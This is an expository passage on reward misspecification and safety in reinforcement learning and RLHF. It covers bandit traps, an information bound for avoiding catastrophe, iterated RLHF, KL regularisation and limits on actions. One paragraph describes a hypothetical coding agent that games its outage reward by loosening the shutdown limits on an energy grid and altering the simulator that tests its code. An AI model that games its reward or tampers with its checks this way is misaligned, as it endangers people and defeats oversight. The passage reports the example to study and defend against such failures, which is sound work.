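In a bandit problem, a bad action affects the reward in only one round, and the next round offers the same choices. Without this assumption, sublinear regret can be impossible. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B either gives 1 every time or, once tried, leaves the learner with 0 in every later round. The learner cannot tell which case it is in without trying B.

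If an algorithm first tries B after $t$ rounds, its regret is about $t/2$ when B is good and about $(T-t)/2$ when B is a trap. These add up to $T/2$, so every algorithm has regret of $T/4$ or more in at least one of the two cases.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related danger. A highly capable agent maximises a fixed reward function $\hat r$ that only approximates the true one, $r^*$. Both score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which is at most what a policy with no knowledge of the environment would achieve. To stay above the threshold, $\hat r$ must contain at least

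$$\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\;d\big(V^\dagger,\,v\big)$$

bits of information about $r^*$. Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates, measured in bits. The number $v$ is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward function, and $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the largest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any given outcome. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ of one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million of them.

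The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, so the number of bits may be far too high. The theorem also requires the designer to fix $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment.

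Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that tests its code. A rater could mark this down afterwards, but a serious blackout might already have happened. They suggest that the agent keep learning preferences while in use, but leave open when that would prevent catastrophe.

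### Better feedback, repeated questions and limits on action

Richer feedback can bring $f$ closer to $u$. Lang and colleagues modelled what the rater sees and believes, and in three of four small tests this replaced a poor learned policy with the best one. In the fourth, the comparisons were consistent with reward functions that lead to different behaviour. The approach requires knowing what the rater believes, although small errors in modelling those beliefs do little harm when the comparisons leave no such ambiguity.

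Feedback during a task can also greatly reduce exploration. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with ten digits and ten options for each. A learner that finds out only whether the lock opened may need up to $10^{10}$ attempts, but 100 are enough if a reliable click confirms each correct digit.

Collecting new comparisons repeatedly reduces the errors in $\hat f$. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each time collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round. The best approach kept all earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from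 the original model each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. Another approach, which optimised the lowest score from any reward model trained up to that round, worked much better with larger reward models.

The interval between questions matters too. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new feedback repeatedly corrected a reward model that predicted a single score, but each time the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust.

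Restricting the policy limits the damage from any error, including a difference between $f$ and $u$. If learned scores lie between 0 and 1, a KL-regularised policy gives each answer at most $e^\eta$ times its probability under the reference policy. With $\eta=1$, a disastrous answer that the reference policy gives once in a million prompts would appear at most 2.7 times in a million. With $\eta=50$, the bound on that answer's probability is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, so it may do no more than limit optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a suitable reward function with very little information can still lead to better results than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

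Developers can also allow only actions that people have already checked. In the example above, the learner would then avoid the trap because it would never try B. But if the best excluded action is better than the best allowed one by $\delta$, the restriction adds $\delta$ to the regret in every round.
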